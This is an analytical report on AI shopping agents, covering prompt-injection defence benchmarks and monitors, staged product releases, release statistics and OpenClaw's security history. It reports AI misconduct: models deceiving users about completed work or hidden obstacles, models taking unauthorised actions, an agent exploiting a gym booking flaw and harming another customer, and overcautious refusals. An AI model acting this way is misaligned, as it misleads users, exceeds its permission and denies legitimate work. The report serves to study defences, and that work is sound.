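Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report the worst result in *AgentDyn*, for which they wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. They argue that AgentDojo makes defences that plan ahead look better than they are, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. All the AgentDyn tasks require this, and each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page that the customer must log in first.

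| Defence added to GPT-4o | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each step | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| PIGuard, a filter for suspicious text | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| DRIFT, which plans ahead but can revise the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL scored zero largely because Li and colleagues included only tasks in which the agent has to respond to what it finds in the shop. CaMeL's program is written before the agent has seen the shop, so it can't do this. A fixed list of six ingredients would suit CaMeL much better, as long as they were all in stock. The researchers also told the agents never to ask for confirmation, which removes the safeguard that real products rely on most. GPT-4o is also an old model. Still, shopping often involves substitutions and login pages,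 so a defence that can't handle them isn't ready for a shopping agent.

### Designs that lose fewer tasks

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) observe in *Kairos* that a legitimate step and the first step of an attack often look the same, so a monitor that must allow or block each step immediately will either stop legitimate work or let attacks through. Kairos can also hold a doubtful step while the agent continues with a private copy of its files. The monitor then decides only when the step is about to become irreversible. By then, later steps may have shown its purpose.

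On AgentDojo, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% with no defence. When Kairos refused every doubtful step instead of holding it, attacks succeeded about as often, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks, about half as many.

Kairos is for coding agents, and it can't hold a request when the agent needs the real answer to continue. But the idea suits a grocery order quite well. The agent can fill a basket freely while the monitor waits, because nothing is irreversible until the payment.

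*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system that keeps strict rules but lets the agent read data before deciding its next step. ELBA checks each program the model writes and lowers the program's privileges once it has read something untrusted. Of AgentDojo's 21 chat tasks, ELBA completed 8 to 10 with its policies on, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With its policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18, and most of its remaining failures were refusals by the model itself.

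All four models in that study, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all of the standard attacks even without policies. On those attacks, the policies reduced the number of completed tasks by a third to a half without improving security. The researchers then simulated a worst case by forcing parts of the agent to obey the planted text. Between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them.

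Whether strict rules are worthwhile depends on how much a hijacked agent could take. With Opus 4.7, ELBA's policies cut completed tasks from 18 to 10 out of 21, or about 38 fewer per 100 attempted. If a completed errand is worth $2 to the user and the policies prevent one successful hijacking in every 1,000 errands, they are worthwhile only if a hijacking would cost more than about $760. That is far above a $120 grocery cap but well below the savings in many bank accounts.

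Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, dispute how studies usually compare agents with and without defences. They define TCR@k as the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k human approvals per task. Studies normally score a defended agent with no approvals (k = 0), but score the undefended agent as if a person had approved everything it did. In practice, agents without strong guarantees need those approvals, while a defended agent doesn't have to ask about an action that its defence can prove is safe.

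By this measure, a safeguard can save the user time. A basic version of the defence cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. The team's own agent, Prudentia, cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier design. Part of the gain comes from letting the user approve a source once. If an email lists ten things to do, the user approves the email and the agent does all ten without asking again.

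The risk is that the user vouches for an email to which somebody else has added an eleventh item. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can also mark chosen data as trusted, and it completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced its contents.

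### Honest payments that look like theft

A list of approved payees is one of the simplest limits that code can enforce. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), such a list blocked every attack on AgentDojo's bank but cut completed tasks from 100% to 80%, because it also stopped a legitimate payment to someone new. One of the two models had resisted every attack without the list, so for that model the list only reduced the tasks completed. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks.

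*The Same Zero* (2026) describes a similar failure in which the list stopped a user from paying a new landlord and refunding a friend. The benchmark gives the landlord the same account number as the attacker, so no list could have allowed one and blocked the other. Real landlords and attackers have different account numbers, but a first rent payment still looks a lot like fraud because it sends a large sum to an unknown account. A shopping agent has the same problem whenever it finds a better price at a shop the user has never tried, and finding such prices is one of the main reasons to have one.

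Filters that read incoming text can have a worse trade-off between safety and usefulness. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one such filter, PIGuard, on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model. Fewer than 10% of the standard attacks succeeded without the filter. PIGuard reduced that to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated to get past the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

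Some safeguards use more computing and make users wait longer. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that Progent, which writes and updates an access policy as the agent works, needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task.

Vague requests save the user the most effort but carry more risk. On AutoDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action most open and 13.9% of the time when the user fully specified the request.

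### Why did OpenAI withdraw Instant Checkout?

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025. ChatGPT users could press "Buy" on a suggested product and confirm the order, shipping and payment without leaving the chat (Fortune, 2025). Walmart (2025) announced in October that it would join, and The Paypers reports that it offered about 200,000 products this way from November. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* says OpenAI removed the feature on March 4, 2026.

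Few people had used the button. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) put its conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, at less than 1%, against an industry average of 3% to 4%. Walmart executive Daniel Danker said conversion was three times lower for items sold inside ChatGPT than for those that sent the customer to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

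Safety checks are the weakest explanation for why customers bought less often inside ChatGPT. Any online shop asks customers to confirm an order, an address and a card. Customers who clicked through to Walmart had to leave the chat and check out there, yet they bought about three times as often as those offered checkout inside ChatGPT. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the products on sale inside ChatGPT may have differed from the rest, but one confirmation screen seems unlikely to produce a gap that large.

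The feature stayed small because few merchants integrated with it. Only around 12 ever went live, according to The Keyword, so most products that ChatGPT recommended had no button. The lack of merchants can't explain Walmart's result, because Walmart had connected a large catalogue and shoppers still preferred its website.

For Walmart, the most likely cause is that the product was worse. Danker called the experience "unsatisfying". The Keyword reports that users tended to prefer familiar sites where they already had accounts and saved payment details, and that OpenAI said Instant Checkout "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". Walmart's replacement puts its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and syncs one basket across the chat, the app and the website, as PPC Land describes. This fixes a shopping problem without changing the safety steps. Some people may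 also have distrusted a chatbot with their card, but the sales figures don't distinguish distrust from a preference for saved accounts.

OpenAI returned to payments in November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which has stricter checks than Instant Checkout had. This suggests that friction did not cause Instant Checkout to fail.

### Can shops keep agents out?

A shop that joins a checkout scheme decides how agents buy from it, but an agent that works through a browser doesn't need the shop's cooperation. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can buy things on Amazon for a user. Amazon went to court over the assistant and claimed that it accessed Amazon's servers in violation of computer hacking laws. The companies' public fight began in November 2025, according to Campbell (2026), in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping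 bot*.

A lower court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted it on August 4, 2026. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claim, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. They reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

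Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. On September 10 the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The injunction is therefore gone, but the appeal didn't decide the lawsuit, which was still under way in August, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

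Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic, but that is broader than the preliminary ruling, which covered only one company's hacking claim. A shop that loses an injunction also doesn't have to serve agents. Amazon, for example, still blocks Muse. For a user, a block by the shop has the same effect as a refusal by the agent.

Shops have commercial as well as safety reasons to resist shopping agents. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable filter doesn't see the shop's other offers or join its loyalty scheme. Amazon announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2026 that included a $50 billion investment, so it doesn't object to AI companies in general. That makes it harder to see its blocking of agents as purely a safety measure, though its worry about reckless agents could also be sincere.

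Fraud filters also block legitimate agents, as OpenAI has warned, but decline rates aren't published, so nobody outside the payment companies can say how often. A false decline is more of a nuisance when an agent is shopping, because a person at a checkout can try another card straight away, while a user who has left the agent to shop may not find out until they need the item.

### When a safeguard makes an agent more useful

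All of the laboratory tests assume that the user has already handed over the task, but surveys suggest that users are often reluctant to do so. In the survey that Shimizu and colleagues cite, most people would hand over routine shopping tasks, but few would let an agent complete a purchase alone. "Shopping tasks" can include comparing prices, which costs nothing if it goes wrong. Most of Yan's participants who set rules in advance also chose to be asked before any spending. They would probably have given less work to an agent without that option, however good it was.

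An agent's usefulness is the number of tasks a user gives it multiplied by the share it completes. If a user gives an unguarded agent five errands a month and it completes 80% of them, it does four. If safeguards lower that share to 60% but the user trusts the agent with ten errands, it does six. ELBA's strict policies cut completed tasks from 18 to 10 of 21, so people would have to delegate 1.8 times as many tasks to get the same number done. A spending cap would require a much smaller increase, because it rarely stops an order that the user wanted.

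Safeguards are most likely to make up for the usefulness they remove when fear of a large loss is holding the user back. Someone who won't give an agent their card may give it a token limited to $120 at two grocers. Someone who wouldn't let it book a flight without checking first may let it find the flight and hold the booking until they have looked at the dates. Extra protection won't win over someone who finds the shop's own website easier, as many Walmart customers apparently did.

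This argument still relies mostly on what people say they would do. A provider could test it by randomly giving customers the same agent with or without a user-set spending cap, then counting how many errands each group hands over and how many the agent completes.

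## How have developers staged the release of agents that can buy?

Developers have mostly released buying agents to more people in stages, without giving the agents more freedom to spend. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon each started with a limited group of users, and their agents normally still asked for approval before purchases as access widened. When the companies explained why they were widening access, they rarely mentioned how often the agents had bought the wrong thing. That evidence takes time to collect, and even a perfect record over thousands of purchases doesn't rule out many serious failures in the next million.

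| Product | Started | First users | How access widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's browser agent | December 2024 | Selected testers | US subscribers to its top plan in May 2025, then to a cheaper plan in January 2026 |
| Operator | January 2025 | US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro | ChatGPT agent replaced it |
| Amazon's Buy for Me | April 2025 | Some US users of Amazon's app | Many more products |
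| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Pro subscribers, but not in most of Europe | Cheaper plans within days |
| Claude for Chrome | August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan | All Max subscribers in November, all paying users in December |
| Dots | September 2026 | Pro and some business customers | ChatGPT Plus and Europe after 64 days |
| ChatGPT Wallet | November 2026 | US Pro subscribers | US Plus subscribers after 19 days |

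### OpenAI's releases

OpenAI tested Operator in two rounds before releasing it. Its staff first tried to make the agent misbehave with no safeguards in place, and OpenAI added safeguards based on what they found. Testers from 20 countries then tried to get around those safeguards. They had to avoid causing real harm, so OpenAI warned that their findings might not include the worst cases. OpenAI released Operator to a small group first. The clearest safety reason it has given is that it wanted to watch real use closely and strengthen the safeguards before a broader release.

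OpenAI also made Operator especially cautious at first. In a standard test that included harmless requests, Operator avoided needless refusals 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. A developer can later reduce such refusals without changing who has access.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it added safeguards partly because the product would reach more users, but computing capacity affected how fast it gave people access. VentureBeat reported that Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, got 400 messages a month, and that Plus subscribers, who paid $20, were due to get access a few days later, with 40 messages a month. OpenAI then made Plus users wait until the following Monday because demand was higher than expected, according to BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High*. The quotas limited how much people could use the agent but not how much it could spend, since one message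 is enough to order a $2,000 laptop.

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and now sends users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. OpenAI also released ChatGPT Work plan by plan, in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*.

OpenAI started with read-only access to bank accounts. In a May 2026 preview, US Pro subscribers could connect their accounts to ChatGPT, which could read balances and transactions but couldn't move money, Quartz (2026) reported. This limit prevented mistaken transfers, but ChatGPT could still give bad financial advice or expose private data.

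OpenAI first offered ChatGPT Wallet only to Pro subscribers aged 18 or over with eligible US-issued cards. It wanted to learn from real use, including whether shops' websites and fraud systems would accept the purchases. On December 2 it opened the Wallet to US Plus subscribers, and dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. Ortiz reports in *Dots opens up* (2026) that more efficient models made the expansion of dots possible and that Europe had waited for regulatory approvals. When dots launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited rollout would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them.

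OpenAI may also have checked how many Wallet purchases went wrong, but Ortiz didn't report that as one of the reasons. After 19 days, OpenAI could have known about declined payments and obvious mistakes, but not yet about all the disputes, because cardholders often have up to 120 days to raise one.

### Anthropic, Google and Amazon

Anthropic came closest to giving a measured safety result as a reason for widening access. It started Claude for Chrome with 1,000 people to find attacks and mistakes that its own tests had missed. The agent asked before making purchases and couldn't open some risky types of sites, including financial services. When Anthropic opened it to all Max subscribers, it published the test in which 1.4% of attacks succeeded against its newest model with improved safeguards. That result is relevant, but the test didn't measure whether the agent picks the right product when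 nobody is attacking it.

According to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Duet, an always-on assistant, as another research preview in October 2026.

Google's agent started as a research prototype called Project Mariner. Before Google built a version into Chrome in January 2026, it described the planned defences, including a second model that checks the agent's actions without reading the web page. The Chrome agent asks the user to confirm sensitive steps such as purchases.

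Amazon's Buy for Me lets customers order from other companies' websites through Amazon's app. After the customer confirms the order, Amazon's agent fills in the checkout on the brand's site. Amazon started with a limited range of brands and grew the catalogue from about 65,000 products to more than 500,000 by November 2025. Some small shops later complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, including items that were out of stock. Adding more shops can therefore cause problems for shop owners who never agreed to take part.

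### Which limits did they relax?

Developers can stage a release along at least seven lines, and the companies used some of them much more than others.

| Line | What the companies did |
|---|---|
| Users | Nearly all started with a small or paying group |
| Countries | Most started in the US or left out parts of Europe |
| Merchants | Amazon added products and brands over time |
| Categories | OpenAI and Anthropic blocked some risky tasks or sites |
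| Amount | No launch in the first table came with a spending cap designed to rise in steps |
| Reversibility | OpenAI used it to decide which tasks needed approval or refusal |
| Independence | Agents gained more freedom to search and work in the background, but not to pay |

A developer can release an agent in a country before releasing its payment feature there. Dots now work in the UK, but OpenAI's payment feature is still available only in the US. Faisal reports that OpenAI has lined up UK retailers including Tesco and suggests using a dot to fill a basket for Christmas dinner.

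Meta didn't start with paying subscribers when it released Muse, which had more than 10 million users within about seven weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to fund Muse by taking a share of transactions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). That would give Meta a reason to want more purchases and fewer interruptions. OpenAI doesn't take a share of Wallet purchases for now, Constantin reported, though it earns money from subscriptions and has its own reasons to grow.

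Starting with a small paying audience limits the total damage, but it doesn't protect any one user. If one user in 10,000 lost $2,000, a trial with 10,000 people would produce one such loss on average. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users by the end of September 2026, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). At the same rate, that many users would have about 10,000 losses, totaling $20 million. A $200 cap would reduce each loss by 90%, however many people were in the trial.

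A high subscription price is also a crude way to choose who takes the risk. People who pay $200 a month can probably afford a bad grocery order more easily than most. But they may give the agent bigger jobs, and they aren't necessarily better at spotting its mistakes.

Limits on which users and countries have access are probably the easiest to change, because a company can do so without altering the product. To stage spending by amount or reversibility, it has to build limits into the payment system and find out whether a shop accepts returns. OpenAI's planned standing permissions would make more use of limits on amount and category.

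### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose a developer follows 3,000 purchases and finds no serious failures, meaning losses of more than $100 that the user can't recover. If every purchase has the same chance p of a serious failure, and the purchases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^3,000

The largest p that would still produce a record this clean at least 5% of the time is

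p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound, and dividing three by the number of purchases gives a quick approximation. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be close to 0.1%, or up to about 1,000 serious failures in a million purchases. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 purchases without a serious failure.

A large company can collect 3,000 purchases in less than a day if 10,000 people each buy three things a week. Finding out which purchases went wrong takes much longer, because the parcels have to arrive and people have to open them. Some people never notice a problem, and if the developer hears about only half of the serious failures, 3,000 purchases with no reports give an upper bound of 0.2% on the rate of serious failures, instead of 0.1%.

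If users approved all 3,000 purchases, the clean record reflects their checks as well as the agent's performance. If users catch two thirds of serious mistakes, roughly the share who stopped the unrequested purchases in Yan's study, the agent on its own could make serious mistakes in up to 0.3% of purchases.

A developer that wants to stop requiring users to approve purchases needs to know what the agent would have bought without approval. The agent could record its intended order before asking for approval, and the developer could count how often users reject or change it. Since people sometimes approve without reading, the developer should also check a random sample of orders after delivery.

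The sample also has to match the purchases that come next, so 3,000 good grocery orders can't justify letting the agent buy plane tickets.

### Why the next million purchases may be worse

The worst losses may be too rare to appear in a trial. Suppose an agent loses $5 in one order out of 50, and $4,000 in one out of 20,000. A trial of 3,000 orders would almost certainly include some $5 losses, but it has about an 86% chance of including no $4,000 loss. The $5 losses average 10 cents per order and the $4,000 losses average 20 cents, so the trial would probably miss two thirds of the expected loss.

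Attackers also have more reason to target an agent once millions of people use it. Suppose attackers reach one purchase in 1,000 during a trial, and half of those attacks succeed. A trial of 3,000 purchases would still have about a 22% chance of ending with no successful attacks. If attackers later reach one purchase in 100, the same agent will fail in 0.5% of purchases, which is five times the upper bound estimated from a trial with no successful attacks.

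But agents change, and a newer model can be worse in ways that matter to shoppers. The security company NeuralTrust summarised test results in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributed this to greater persistence, the trait that Anthropic blamed for most of Claude's unintended actions on real websites.

OpenAI scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI launched dots on GPT-6 Astra, which it considered much better aligned. A shopping agent that deceived users in the same way as the scrapped model might say it had cancelled an order when it hadn't.

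OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses "blocker deception", where a model doesn't tell the user about an obstacle to its work. In two of OpenAI's tests, the GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did, though they did about as well on most other alignment tests. A shopping agent with a similar fault could leave spinach out of a lasagne order because the shop had run out, and not tell the user.

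OpenAI has gone from Operator to ChatGPT agent, ChatGPT Work, dots and the Wallet in less than two years, and has changed models several times. Each product benefits from what the company learned from the last one, but Operator and dots are different agents, so clean records for the two can't be combined.

### A release plan for a careful developer

Companies have published parts of a sensible release plan, but none of the companies above has published a full plan for agents that spend money, including which results would lead the company to widen or reduce access. The table separates what companies have published from steps they could add.

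| Part of the plan | Published practice | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | Eligible users, and test results for approval and attacks | Pass marks set before each step |
| Loss budget | Planned spending limits set by users | A maximum average loss, and a maximum loss per user |
| Incident reporting | Reports on some incidents and general disclosure policies | Regular counts of wrong orders, refunds and successful attacks |
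| Rollback | Occasional decisions to withdraw a model | Triggers chosen in advance |
| Model changes | New safety tests | A trial of the old and new models on real orders |

OpenAI already sets thresholds in advance for other dangers. Its *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, explains that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and so needed stronger safeguards. That system is meant for catastrophic harms, not mistaken purchases, but a developer could use the same method for spending by deciding which results are acceptable before it sees them.

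A possible set of stages, with illustrative numbers, looks like this:

| Stage | Who | What the agent can buy | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff, with company money | Test orders from real shops | Every purchase |
| 2 | 1,000 volunteers | Returnable goods and groceries, up to $50 an order and $200 a month | Every purchase |
| 3 | 100,000 users | The same | Every purchase |
| 4 | 1,000 volunteers from stage 3 | Groceries only, with the same spending limits | Standing permission |
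| 5 | 100,000 users | The same as stage 4 | Standing permission |

After the staff trial, each stage mainly changes either the number of users or the agent's independence, which makes it easier for the developer to find the cause if failures rise. OpenAI instead changed both on December 2, when it released dots to more users and countries and added a way to sign in to websites with saved passwords. That was quicker, but it will make any change in the error rate harder to explain.

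Purchases that the user can't undo, such as non-refundable tickets, should have a separate trial that requires approval for each one. Developers should keep bank transfers to new recipients blocked until they have much better evidence.

Before stage 4, the developer could require 3,000 grocery orders that the agent would have placed on its own, with no serious failures found on later inspection. Because these orders are capped at $50, the threshold for a "serious" failure should be lower here, such as an unrecovered loss of $20. The developer should also test the agent against attackers who can learn from failed attempts, then wait perhaps 60 days after the last order so that most complaints have time to arrive. Some disputes would still come later, which is one reason to begin stage 4 with volunteers.

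Suppose the developer's loss budget allows an average unrecovered loss of 10 cents per order. If serious failures happen in at most 0.1% of orders and a spending cap limits the loss from each to $50, they add at most 5 cents per order. If another 1% of orders have minor failures that cost $4 each, they add 4 cents, bringing the total to 9 cents. With a $600 cap, serious failures alone could cost 60 cents per order. A trial with no serious failures is therefore more useful when the cap is low, because the cap limits losses from failures too rare to appear in the trial.

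The monthly cap of $200 per user would limit the 1,000 volunteers' total losses to $200,000 a month, even if every purchase went wrong. The developer could set that money aside to refund them. At stage 3 the same cap allows losses of up to $20 million a month, so a cap that protects each user well may still be too high for the company.

The developer should make reporting a wrong item as easy as approving an order. It should also count the mistakes users catch before paying, since those show what could happen without approval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, includes a section on incident response and disclosure, but shoppers can't learn from a general policy how often a particular agent buys the wrong thing. Published error counts would also need the total number of purchases, because 50 wrong orders is a bad result out of 1,000 but a very good one out of a million.

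**Rollback.** Some failures should stop the trial immediately, such as a payment above the cap, because that means the code enforcing the limit has failed. For other serious failures, the developer needs a threshold that chance alone would rarely reach. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 orders will contain one failure on average and has only about a 2% chance of containing four or more, so four failures would be a reasonable threshold. If the true rate had risen to 0.5%, a single batch would reach that threshold about 73% of the time.

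A developer can usually roll back a release without switching the agent off, by requiring approval for each purchase again, cancelling unused payment tokens and pausing new standing permissions. It also has to tell users which orders the agent will no longer place. Otherwise someone who relies on it for cat food may only find out when they run out.

When OpenAI put a new model into Operator in May 2025, it kept the same layers of safeguards and trained the model further on when to ask the user for confirmation and when to refuse. A careful developer would do the same and rerun every test, including those the old model passed easily. It could then give the new model to a small random group of users while the rest keep the old one. If 1% of the old model's orders are wrong, the developer needs about 2,300 orders on each model for an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 2%.

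That comparison won't find a fault that occurs once in 20,000 orders. After a major update, the developer should therefore temporarily bring back purchase approval or lower the spending cap, even if the old model's record justified more freedom.

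## Should agents prove useful on low-stakes tasks before they are hardened?

Developers can reasonably find out what a buying agent is good for before they finish hardening it, as long as its mistakes cause only small losses. A small task doesn't guarantee this, because an agent that can also read its user's email could lose far more than $15 on a $15 order. Useful but poorly protected agents can also spread fast, as OpenClaw did in 2026. Developers therefore have to add a few protections first, above all a spending cap and separate payment details.

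### The case for usefulness first

Hardening an agent means making it resistant to mistakes and attacks, which takes time and money. The argument for leaving most of it until later goes like this:

1. Nobody knows in advance which tasks people will hand to an agent.
2. Hardening an agent for every task is wasteful, and a developer who guesses wrong may protect the wrong thing.
3. Cheap, reversible tasks reveal what people really use the agent for and how it fails.
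4. The losses from such tasks are small.
5. Developers should therefore learn from those tasks first, then harden whatever proves valuable.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, is the best-known defence of learning from real use, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. OpenAI held back its early language model GPT-2 because it worried about misuse. It now thinks that decision made sense only if powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. It argues that if AI improves steadily instead, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one.

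OpenAI doesn't go as far as the argument above. It also promises tests before each release and says the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. If a model is too risky for general release, OpenAI may offer it only to trusted users or in constrained settings.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised even this version, arguing that the post biases the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. His objection is about the burden of proof. It seems fair to release an agent that can only buy cereal unless somebody shows that it does harm, but if an agent can empty a savings account, the developer should have to show that it is safe.

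Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, has come closer to putting the full argument into practice. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), Steinberger says it is hard to balance convenience against safe default settings. Users complained when the team tightened restrictions, but looser restrictions risked security incidents.

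### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is mostly true. Willison quotes OpenAI's warning, made when it launched Operator, that users might find "novel use cases". Steinberger once sent his agent an audio message, which he hadn't built it to handle. According to an interview summary by Stellar Moments, the agent converted the file, found an OpenAI access key on his computer and used it to have the message transcribed. A test plan is unlikely to have included that. When critics called it a security risk, Steinberger replied that he had put the key there for the agent to use.

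The developer of a buying agent knows in advance that the agent will spend money and will probably read text written by strangers. The developer can prepare for both without knowing what people will want to buy.

The second premise is partly true. Suppose an agent could do ten kinds of task, each would cost $200,000 to harden, and only two will turn out to be valuable. Waiting to find out which two before hardening any saves the developer $1.6 million. If finding them takes 100,000 trial orders, waiting is cheaper overall as long as the average loss is below $16 an order. Losses in a grocery trial should easily stay below that. However, users bear those losses unless the developer refunds them out of its savings.

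The sum also assumes that each task needs its own protection. But a spending cap works the same way for cat food and concert tickets. The developer will need one if any of the ten tasks succeeds, so waiting to build it saves almost nothing. It makes more sense to delay work that only one task needs, such as checking ingredient lists against a user's diet.

OpenAI has since reported good evidence for the third premise in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. This worked because OpenAI was monitoring the model closely, but a shopper at home may not notice a bad deal, as happened to people with weaker agents in Anthropic's office market.

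Testing agents on low-stakes tasks also reveals mostly low-stakes uses. The security company Aikido reports that people used OpenClaw to clear thousands of emails in days and to run entire businesses through Telegram messages. Sophos, another security company, considered OpenClaw safe only in a disposable, isolated sandbox with no sensitive data. That would prevent most of the damage, but tests there can't show whether people want help with their real email. This matters less for groceries, where the useful task is itself low-stakes.

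### OpenClaw as a test case

OpenClaw is a good test of whether losses stay small and whether hardening follows. Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By late August 2026, GitHub users had given it about 388,000 stars, which work like bookmarks.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) lists what OpenClaw could do by January, including shopping, scheduling and sending emails. *Agents Unleashed*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concluded that OpenClaw shows agents can be "immensely useful", but called for careful security precautions. Most of the evidence of usefulness comes from enthusiasts, though there were many of them. One of the project's maintainers said it gave him more time to play with his three children.

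Palo Alto Networks noted that OpenClaw needed access to its user's passwords, browser cookies and all the files on the computer to work as designed. Security problems appeared within weeks. According to Penligent, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 21,000 installations exposed to the public internet by January 31. Researchers also found hundreds of malicious add-ons in ClawHub, OpenClaw's add-on marketplace, and attacks that started when the agent read a Google Doc. The security company Tenable warned of fake extensions that used one of the project's earlier names and installed malware.

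Some fixes came quickly. In February the security company AISLE said it had found and helped to fix 15 of the 73 flaws disclosed by then. It added that millions of people were running OpenClaw but very few were checking it for security problems. The project also added malware scanning to its marketplace, according to StationLM's *OpenClaw*, which summarizes an interview with Steinberger. But in June, Fadilpašić's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (2026) reported more malicious add-ons, including two that stole information from Macs.

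When the project was five months old, it had received 1,142 security reports, about 17 a day, and 99 of them were labelled "critical". In *State of the Claw*, a talk from that time, Steinberger said the team had closed 60%, which left roughly 450 open. He argued that severity labels often exaggerate the practical danger, because some attacks only work on set-ups that the project advises against. That is a fair point, but the thousands of exposed installations suggest that many users hadn't followed the advice.

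OpenClaw had a professional security audit about ten months after the project started. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, two of them serious and none critical, and that the project fixed all those it could act on. A recurring fault was that permissions didn't carry over correctly between the steps of a task. The audit also showed that an agent working for a long time must keep checking its permissions so that it stops as soon as the user withdraws one, as a shopper who cancels an agent's permission to spend would expect.

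OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, added a sandbox for untrusted code that users had to turn on themselves, and it stored passwords and other secrets without encryption, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

OpenClaw was hardened after it proved useful, because its popularity attracted researchers, companies and money. It also attracted criminals, who arrived months before the audit. Built In's *What Is OpenAI Getting From the OpenClaw Deal?* argues that OpenAI hired Steinberger for what he had learned from the project about how agents fail in real use. But OpenClaw was not a fair test of the argument's fourth premise, because an agent with all its owner's passwords isn't doing low-stakes work, even when the task is small.

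### When is a $15 purchase low-stakes?

The most serious objection to the argument is that a task's stakes depend on what the agent can access. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, blame the insecurity of such agents on a combination of untrusted input, independent action, add-ons and privileged access to the computer, none of which depends on how important the user's request is.

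In August 2026, a user asked an OpenClaw agent to make a gym booking. The task was trivial and nobody was attacking the agent, but ClawBeat's *Security leaders must prepare for likely threats, not sensationalized agentic attacks* (2026) reports that it exploited a flaw in the gym's booking platform and changed the queue. Another customer reportedly lost their place on a waiting list (Bonk, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, 2026).

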